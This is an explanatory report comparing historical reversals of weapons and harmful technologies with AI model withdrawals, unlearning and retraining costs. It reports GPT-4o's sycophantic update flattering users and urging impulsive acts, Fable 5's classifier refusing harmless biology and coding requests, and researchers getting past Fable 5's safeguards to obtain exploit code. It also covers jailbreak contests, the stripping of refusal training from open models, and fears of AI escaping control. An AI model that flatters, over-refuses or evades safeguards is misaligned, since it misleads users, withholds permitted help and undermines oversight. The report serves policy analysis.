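After the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and gave scientists grants for civilian research. A similar centre opened in Ukraine. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the Moscow centre moved to Kazakhstan.

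The best evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less willing. But the survey measured only what people said they might do, and the grant winners may have been the scientists with the best prospects at home anyway.

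In 2007 American auditors were more critical of a related programme run by the US Department of Energy. They found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists it had paid had never claimed any weapons experience. Staff at ten institutes in Russia and Ukraine said the money helped them recruit younger scientists. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that skills fade without new practitioners, such grants could preserve a weapons institute's expertise. A government that keeps these institutes open to stop their knowledge spreading may therefore also stop it from disappearing.

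Few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have sold their skills abroad. In 2011 the IAEA said a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives research. Newspapers identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent decades at a Soviet weapons laboratory. Danilenko said he had only taught Iranians to make tiny diamonds with explosives. That is a real industry, and MacKenzie and Spinardi had named it among the civilian uses of the skills needed for implosion.

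Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where countries such as Iran found their workforce if they were not hiring unemployed Soviet scientists. Khan's career suggests that civilian industry was one source. He learned about centrifuges while working for a Dutch company in the early 1970s, in an ordinary job that no programme for weapons scientists would have covered.

### How long would rebuilding take?

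A country needs more than skill to rebuild a weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, also lists uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The times below are rough estimates from past cases, for a country with reasonable industry and a government determined to go ahead.

| What the country wants back | Likely time | Basis for the estimate |
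|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon, with no fissile material left | About four to ten years | The Soviet Union took four years; South Africa took eight from starting its enrichment plant to having enough uranium for a core |
| Simple nuclear weapon, with HEU in store | Months to two years | South Africa finished its first device soon after it had the uranium |
| Nerve agent | Months for kilograms; a year or two for an arsenal | Aum Shinrikyo and Iraq |
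| CFC-11 | Weeks to months | Small workshops in China |
| Leaded petrol | Weeks | Factories still make the lead additive for aircraft fuel |

The nerve-agent estimate is less certain than it looks. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, began work on nerve agents in 1993, made its first sarin the same year, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. But the large sarin plant it built never worked properly. In 2001, Saddam Hussein's industry minister told him that Iraq could make mustard gas within six months but that sarin and VX would take longer.

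The cases in the first row vary the most. A country that still had an enrichment plant would rearm much faster, and one whose last bomb engineers had died might take longer, although no country has tried to rearm after giving up a nuclear arsenal.

The time needed to rebuild a technology does not predict whether anyone will rebuild it. Chinese producers made CFC-11 again because it was cheaper than the alternatives. Refineries could put lead back into petrol just as easily, but the lead would ruin the catalytic converters in most modern cars. A writer for Common Dreams likewise says that physicists have not forgotten Project Orion, a plan to drive a rocket with a series of nuclear explosions, but that nobody wants to build the rocket.

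## What conditions did the successful reversals share?

No single condition explains every reversal, but the owners' loss of interest in the technology helped most. For each reversal, the table shows which of eight conditions might have made it possible. "In part" means a condition applied only to some owners or uses, or only weakly.

| Condition | Where it held | Reversed without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
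| A working substitute | Leaded petrol; in part CFCs, chemical weapons, Kazakhstan | South Africa, Ukraine | Necessary for everyday products, though it can arrive after the decision |
| Low remaining value to the owner | South Africa, Kazakhstan, American and Russian chemical weapons; in part Ukraine, CFCs, leaded petrol | Syria's declared chemical weapons | Closest to necessary |
| Few owners or producers | All except leaded petrol | Leaded petrol | Helpful if the owners are willing to stop |
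| Visible harm with a clear cause | CFCs, chemical weapons; in part Kazakhstan, Ukraine | South Africa, leaded petrol | Helpful where public opinion counts |
| A trace that outsiders can check | South Africa, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, CFCs, leaded petrol; in part chemical weapons | Iraq's anthrax | Needed to prove a reversal but not to start one |
| Payment or trade pressure | Ukraine, Kazakhstan, CFCs; in part South Africa, Russia's chemical weapons | American chemical weapons, American leaded petrol | Helpful, sometimes decisive |
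| A favourable political or security change | South Africa, Kazakhstan, chemical weapons; in part Ukraine | CFCs, leaded petrol | Probably necessary for weapons |
| Slow reconstitution | Ukraine, Kazakhstan; in part South Africa, chemical weapons | CFCs, leaded petrol | Incidental to the decision, important afterwards |

A technology's low value matters most when it is low for the people who could block the reversal. Ethyl wanted to keep selling lead and drivers wanted cheap petrol, but neither could stop the EPA once the large refiners had accepted the limits. India still wants DDT and Russia still sells asbestos, and both have been able to block stricter rules. The main exception is Assad's government, which still valued its chemical weapons but gave up the declared ones to avoid air strikes, while hiding others.

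Having few owners can make a technology easier or harder to roll back. De Klerk could end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme quickly because he had few people to persuade. DDT and asbestos also have few producer countries, but under consensus rules a few countries are enough to block a ban.

South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs without replacing them, but households would not have accepted the end of refrigeration. Having a substitute is not enough, since asbestos roofing has stayed in use even though builders have long had alternatives. A government might even be less willing to disarm if rebuilding its weapons would be slow, because it would be giving up more.

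### Theories of reversal

Political scientists have mostly studied countries that stopped before they had a bomb. Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started, and notes that they abandoned most of them. In 1963 the US Defense Department expected eight more countries to get the bomb, for a total of twelve nuclear powers. It thought that cost, lack of military need, legal limits, foreign reactions and moral pressure might hold other countries back. There are now nine nuclear powers, as Knox and Squassoni (2021) point out. Only South Africa has dismantled weapons it built itself.

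Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged other governments to stop. He also warns that some of those governments may be hedging, stopping short of a bomb while keeping the ability to build one fairly quickly. American pressure and money clearly mattered in Ukraine. South Africa fits this account less well, because Stumpf thought American fuel cut-offs had pushed his country towards the bomb.

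Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) looks instead at how leaders stay in power. She compares East Asia with the Middle East and argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons, because sanctions would hurt their supporters. Leaders who rely on self-sufficiency and the army have less to lose. This helps explain why de Klerk, who wanted to reopen the economy, gave up weapons that Botha had kept under similar sanctions.

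Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) emphasises the opinion of other governments. She distinguishes between leaders who come to believe that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless, leaders who still want them but fear disapproval, and leaders who copy countries they admire. De Klerk's wish to make South Africa respectable suggests that disapproval mattered. This explanation is hard to test against Solingen's theory in the South African case, because joining the NPT promised both respectability and trade.

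Rules can also lower a technology's value, according to research on environmental treaties. For CFCs, Barrett emphasises the trade restrictions, while Parson emphasises the substitutes that regulation prompted. Leaded petrol did not need a treaty of this kind because much of the lead stays near the road, so a country that removes it protects its own children whatever its neighbours do.

### North Korea froze its plants but kept them

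North Korea's nuclear deal with the United States collapsed after eight years, even though the program had a single owner, the compensation was generous and inspectors were on site. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. Under the Agreed Framework, signed on 21 October 1994, it froze all of them under IAEA monitoring. Technicians sealed about 8,000 used fuel rods in cans. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

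In return, an international consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. The United States would also arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea did not have to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium production until much of the reactor project was complete, and it could wait until the end of the project to finish dismantling its old plants.

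Both sides fell short of their commitments. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. North Korea had bought enrichment technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments the next month. The country expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

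Defenders of the deal with North Korea argue that it kept the Yongbyon plutonium out of bombs for eight years and that Washington should not have let it collapse over enrichment. They have a point, since much of the promised payment never arrived. But the centrifuge purchases suggest that North Korea was hedging even while the freeze held. It had lost its Soviet protector while South Korea grew richer, so its government had more reason to want a bomb, whereas South Africa's had less. The order of the steps also made it easy for North Korea to back out. It kept its plutonium and its plants, whereas Ukraine sent its warheads abroad as the reactor fuel arrived.

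### Five countries leave the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Members have destroyed more than 55 million, and 157 of the 162 current members report having no stocks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five governments cited a growing danger from Russia, although Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat.

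Some of their armies had recently said that they could manage without the mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* records that Latvia's armed forces opposed withdrawal in January 2024. Their commander said that modern weapons worked better and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was no need to leave, three months before his defence minister recommended it. In 2022 Finland's forces had said that the mines were not a critical capability. So these countries had substitutes, and their officers saw little value in the mines. The ministers' view prevailed, and they wanted to keep their options open in case of war.

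Rebuilding the stocks looks quick and fairly cheap. Finland had not made mines since 1981 and had destroyed about a million by 2015, so an army colonel described it as practically starting from zero (e15's *Evropa se vrací ke zbraním, které zabíjejí i desítky let po válkách*). It now plans to buy another million for about €100 million. It has identified about six Finnish companies that could make them and aims to start production by 2028 (Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*).

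Poland finished destroying its mines in 2016. In March 2026 it announced plans to acquire 14.7 million, which would give it one of the largest stocks in the world (ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona en Polonia* (2026)). Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

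Leaving the treaty was easy because a member that is not at war can leave after six months' notice. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) reports that the remaining members expressed "regret" but imposed no penalty. The treaty still makes it harder for Finland to rearm, since most of its defence partners are members and cannot sell it mines, but this is a much weaker deterrent than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

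Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty because it was at war. In July 2025 it announced a suspension instead, which the treaty does not allow. Ukraine argued in a draft law that it had joined relying on the security promises of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that Ukraine knew the treaty would apply in wartime, and the other members rejected the suspension. Ukraine's legal argument is weak, but its complaint is understandable. By breaking its promise, Russia damaged the mine ban as well as the nuclear agreement.

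The ban still holds in most of the world, and Lebanon joined it during a conflict. Even so, the withdrawals suggest that a weapons reversal depends on the threat staying low after disarmament. South Africa has not faced a renewed threat of that kind, because no war like the one in Angola has returned to its borders.

### How much can these cases prove?

There are too few cases to separate the effects of the eight conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 256 possible combinations, and the table covers only six main reversals. Four of those involved weapons and sped up as the Cold War ended, so they may be closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Liberman ran into the same problem when studying South Africa alone.

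Looking only at successful reversals also makes it hard to tell which conditions mattered. A condition cannot be necessary if a reversal succeeded without it, but one that all the successes shared may still have made no difference, because the failures may have had it too. For example, North Korea had payment and inspectors, and the landmine ban had visible harm, with at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025.

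Failed and forgotten cases are also harder to find. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that weapons nobody built leave little trace in public memory, and that historians may wrongly assume they were never practical. People can easily make a similar mistake about finished reversals by concluding that the owners gave up a weapon because it was worthless. Evidence from before the decision, such as the South African memorandum of September 1988, is safer. Even that kind of evidence can mislead, since anyone relying on Latvia's military assessment, which also came before the decision, would have predicted the wrong outcome. Levite (2019) stresses that research on nuclear reversals depends on good primary sources, and South Africa burned many of its own.

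The effect of visible harm is also hard to measure. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, but could not tell how much such events cause opposition rather than just give opponents a memorable example.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates the effect of public protest, a factor the table leaves out. He defines protest broadly enough to include open letters and media campaigns. For each outcome, he estimates how many percentage points protest added to its chance, so a figure of 10 could mean a rise from 60 to 70 per cent.

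| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| First national CFC bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter CFC treaty from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |

Harrison calls these ranges confidence intervals, but he did not calculate them from data. He spent two to four hours researching each case and warns that he may have missed important facts. He discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI and says he tried to limit the effect on his judgement.

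Harrison's estimate for Kazakhstan seems reasonable if it refers to the missiles. Protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, but the missiles were a separate issue. Harrison is also unsure how much protest contributed to the stricter CFC treaty. Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of CFC spray cans in Britain, and the aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation, but possibly because substitutes had become more profitable.

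## When an AI model is withdrawn, does its capability go too?

Withdrawing an AI model usually does not remove the capability. The company stops people using the model but almost always keeps its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and could switch it back on within hours. Even if the company deleted the weights, it would still have the knowledge and computing power to train another model. Most AI withdrawals so far have therefore been easier to reverse than South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear bombs.

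### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security holes in software. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has far more safeguards. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, wherever they lived. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

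The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and prompt it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale. But if its results are right, the order took away capabilities that people could still get from several other models.

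On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports complaints that the model had got worse and refused basic biology questions.

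The model's capability stayed the same when the product changed. The classifier screens the model's inputs and outputs, and selected customers can still use more of its capability through Mythos 5. Anthropic did not have to rebuild anything because it had kept the weights.

The order was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model worldwide. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls it the first to suspend general access at all, but in spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access there too, after making some changes.

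### OpenAI undoes an update, then a retirement

OpenAI has reversed itself twice over GPT-4o, a model it launched in 2024. The first time, it withdrew an update that had reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 and made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On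 Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the old version, and presumably few users wanted to keep a three-day-old update.

GPT-4o was harder to withdraw because people had grown attached to it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The company reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some said they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

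OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not bring the model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had by then built more warmth and more choice of personality into newer models, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If the total includes free users, most of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o. Still, the sequence resembles the end of CFCs in inhalers, where patients had to switch once the replacements were good enough.

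Even this retirement was partial. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In February the company also left the model in its API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. A company can also keep a retired model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, partly so that it could bring old models back.

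OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of restraint, because the public never had it. In September 2026 the company decided not to release the model, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Governments switch off their own systems

Public agencies have a longer record of withdrawing automated systems than AI companies do. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, found 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. These systems made decisions automatically or helped officials make them, for example by scoring people for the risk of crime, child abuse or benefit fraud.

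| When the government stopped | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| During investigation or development | 3 |
| After a pilot | 9 |
| After putting the system into use | 31 |
| Before any known use, through a ban or moratorium | 18 |

Only the 31 systems already in use count as rollbacks. The bans mostly concern facial recognition, and some of them may also count, because police forces could have been trying out commercial software without telling anyone.

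The most common reason for stopping the 61 systems was the government's own doubt that they worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from campaigners played a part in 26 and legal action in 19. Stopping systems already in use seems to have taken more pressure. Of the 31 cancellations of such systems, 17 involved critical press coverage, and 18 came about through a government review or a legal challenge.

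Australia's "robodebt" scheme ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press reports and court cases. From 2016, it compared people's welfare payments with their tax records and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments. It often assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly, which is wrong for anyone with irregular work, and it left them to prove that they owed nothing. In Michigan, a system with a similar flaw wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015.

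A government can easily rebuild a system that mostly combines records it already holds. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, which pooled data from several agencies to flag possible benefit fraud, violated human rights, and the government stopped using it. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, found so many abandoned AI systems that had been brought back that they describe resurrection as a likely outcome. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" and found 143 entries. They dropped 52, some because AI was not really involved and others because the owner had only modified the system or had brought it back. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but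 continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the part that analysed faces and kept selling the rest.

That left 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had launched. The share that had launched is high because journalists and campaigners rarely hear about systems that never do. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Many of those ended before launch, usually because of technical problems or a shortage of money or staff. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases but to few of the survey cases.

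### Orders to delete, withdraw or recall

Some American orders go beyond restricting access and require a company to destroy the model. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, which had used photos from its storage app to train facial recognition without properly telling customers. The company had to delete both the photos and the models. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the decision as a sign that regulators would be willing to order companies to delete models. The FTC made similar demands of the diet company WW in 2022, over data collected from children, and of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

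The FTC's deletion orders punish a company for how it got its data and do not try to remove a capability from the world. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a new facial recognition model that used none of the app's photos. It lost the old weights but went on selling the same kind of product. A deletion order takes away a head start and makes unlawful data a bad investment, which is probably all the FTC wanted.

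Governments can also undo their own orders. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. In December 2025 it set the order aside, citing President Trump's executive order on AI, as *FTC Updates (December 22-26, 2025)* (2026) records.

The European Union has given itself a broader power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under *Article 92*, it can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. A provider that refuses a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model risks a fine of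 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it or disabling it there. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can do both at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A company that has published its model's weights can take down the download page, but it cannot retrieve or disable copies that others have already downloaded.

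### Copies that nobody can call back

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot see what they do with it, switch it off or send them a safer version. Users with some skill can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

A developer can quickly lose control of a model once it shares the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them online, and copies kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests. In 2024, the AI company Runway removed its popular image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the main site for sharing models, but other users soon put copies back.

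*The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that regulation of open-weight models would already come too late because people have downloaded and preserved them. That is right about existing models but less persuasive about future ones, since a rule could still stop a developer from publishing new weights. Such a rule would have to apply in several countries, though. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes China as having embraced open-weight models.

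Open models also limit what a government gains by withdrawing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. If either figure holds, permanently withdrawing a leading closed model would keep its general level of ability from the public for less than a year. A particular skill might take longer to appear in open models, or might already be there, as Anthropic claimed about the code in the Amazon report.

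*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the six months by which open models trail closed ones could help if the closed models turn out to be safe and the open ones dangerous. The closed models would then have that time to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. The paper treats deliberate misuse, by hackers for example, as a greater concern, because six months is not much time to prepare for it, at least in places that are slow to fix their software.

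### The falling price of training it again

Suppose that every copy of a model has gone. Somebody could still train a new one of similar ability, and the price of doing so falls every year as training methods improve and chips get cheaper. If a training run costs *C*₀ today and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, the cost after *t* years is:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

With *g* = 3, a run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 33 million after one year and 11 million after two. The formula can also be turned round to show how long deleting a model would keep it from somebody with a budget of *B*:

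*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *B*) / ln *g*

The last column below uses a budget of 1 million dollars. All the figures are illustrations, starting from a 100-million-dollar run.

| Yearly factor *g* | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $67 million | $44 million | $20 million | 11.4 years |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million | 4.2 years |
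| 5 | $20 million | $4 million | $160,000 | 2.9 years |

Deleting a model might therefore keep it from a small group for three years or eleven, depending on *g*, and researchers disagree about *g*. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8 before counting cheaper chips. Their margin of error was five to fourteen months, which puts *g* between about 1.8 and 5.3.

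In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to trace where the gains had come from. They tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models and added an estimate for the ones they had not tested. Together these explained less than a hundredfold improvement over the whole period, or only about 1.5-fold a year. They attributed most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. The estimates were still in dispute when Ho and colleagues returned to the question in December 2025.

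If Gundlach and colleagues are right, *g* depends on who re-creates the model. Better methods would quickly lower a large company's cost of training a big model, but would help someone training a small one much less. Deletion would therefore be more useful against small groups than the middle row of the table suggests, and less useful against large companies and governments, which could afford the original training run anyway.

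The formula also leaves out some factors that make it harder to catch up and others that make it easier. A developer has to pay for staff, data and experiments as well as the final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. A later developer can skip many of the dead ends because researchers publish a lot of what works, but may lack the first team's tacit knowledge. It also needs enough advanced chips, which money cannot always buy quickly.

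Copying from another model can be much cheaper than training from scratch. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University took a small version of LLaMA and trained it further on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The result, Alpaca, cost less than 600 dollars and gave answers in a similar style to the OpenAI model's, though it was far weaker on hard questions. Stanford took the public demonstration offline within days. Chappidi and Singh note that critics had worried about misinformation, while the university's public statement mentioned the running costs. The researchers had already published their data and code, which other people used to make their own versions.

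### Taking one ability out of a model

Developers would rather remove a dangerous skill, such as help with making biological weapons, than withdraw a whole model. Removing a skill this way is called unlearning, and most attempts start from a finished model. In 2025 Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested several leading techniques and found that a small amount of further training brought the abilities back. The techniques had mostly suppressed the abilities without removing them, and other studies from that year reached similar results.

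Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained this way resisted much longer attempts to restore the ability and lost little of their general skill. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. In December 2025 a team that included Anthropic researchers tried a third approach, steering the unwanted knowledge into one part of a model during training and then deleting that part. Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as much retraining as after a standard unlearning technique. All these models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results may not apply to those.

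The IAEA's rule for South Africa's bomb parts, which compares the cost of restoring a part with the cost of making a new one, is also a useful test for AI capabilities. An ability that returns after a little retraining fails the test by a wide margin, because training a new model costs vastly more. Filtering the training data comes closer to passing, since anyone who wants the ability has to supply the missing material and do a substantial part of the training.

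How much it matters that a capability remains in a model depends on who holds the weights. Fable 5's users cannot retrain the model, so Anthropic can rely on a classifier without removing the ability itself. A developer that publishes its weights cannot stop users from modifying the model, so neither a filter nor light unlearning would protect it for long.

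## Could AI capabilities meet the conditions for reversal?

Whether AI capabilities could be rolled back depends on the target. The easiest target is a single hosted model, which runs only on its developer's servers and which the developer can withdraw at any time. Removing a particular dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, from every model that has it is much harder. Rolling back general capability above some level, meaning everything that models of that strength can do, would be harder than any past reversal. If no deployed model has reached that level yet, staying below it is restraint rather than rollback.

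### Eight conditions, three targets

| Condition | One hosted model | One dangerous ability | General capability above some level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working substitute | Yes, usually a newer model | In part | Only for narrow uses |
| Low remaining value to the owner | Yes, once a successor is out | Low for most users, high for attackers and armies | No, and the value is rising |
| Few owners or producers | Yes, one | Not if open models have it | Few can train such models, but many may hold copies |
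| Visible harm with a clear cause | Sometimes | In part | Not yet |
| A trace that outsiders can check | Withdrawal yes, deletion no | Weak | Training yes, copying no |
| Payment or trade pressure | Rarely needed | In part | Possible, through chips |
| A favourable political or security change | Not needed | In part | No |
| Slow reconstitution | No | Only if the training data left it out | Only if the chips go too |

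Newer models usually replace older ones, which is why OpenAI could eventually retire GPT-4o. A dangerous ability is harder to remove because defenders want it too. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 to repair security holes, and a model that could not find the holes would be useless for that work. Narrower systems could do some of the work of general models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would allow self-driving cars and other single-purpose systems. But people like general models largely because one model can do thousands of unrelated jobs, and no set of narrow systems would cover them all.

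Of the conditions for past reversals, low value to the owner came closest to being necessary, and general AI capability is far from meeting it. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Companies are also starting to depend on the models. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company that needs a model to write and maintain its software would find it hard to give up. South Africa's armed forces, by contrast, had no battle plans that relied on nuclear weapons.

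Most people have no use for help with cyberattacks, so an AI company loses little by refusing to provide it. Armies, intelligence services and criminals do want this help, and they are the least likely to give it up once they have it.

Few companies can train the strongest models, because each run takes thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. Agreement among so few companies looks feasible. But anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so nobody knows how many people hold existing capabilities.

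Some of the harm from AI is visible, but its cause is often hard to determine. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious people, and notes that an incident may be the fault of the system, its user or its manufacturer. Supporters of a halt worry most that a system will permanently escape human control. This has not happened, and if it did, it would probably be too late to learn from it.

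Outsiders can test a hosted model for a dangerous ability, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Inspectors looking for undeclared weapons have the same problem. Finke describes a 2025 test by Zou and colleagues, who gave people good incentives to make a protected model produce harmful output. After about 3,000 hours, none of the testers had succeeded on all ten cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

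Treaty members could apply trade pressure through the supply of chips. Under MIRI's draft, countries outside the treaty could not own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence, and members would restrict exports of chips and the machines that make them. This is harsher than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which covered only CFCs and related products. Members could also offer rewards. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA and the OPCW help members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could include similar sharing of safe applications.

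The end of a conflict helped bring about the weapons reversals of the 1990s. The United States and China are still rivals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist.

Withdrawn models and suppressed abilities are usually quick to restore. The time needed to rebuild general capability depends on what chips remain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more if governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that supply them. They do not propose this, because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI. They accept that a country breaking the treaty they propose might therefore be able to move quickly.

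### Checking through chips

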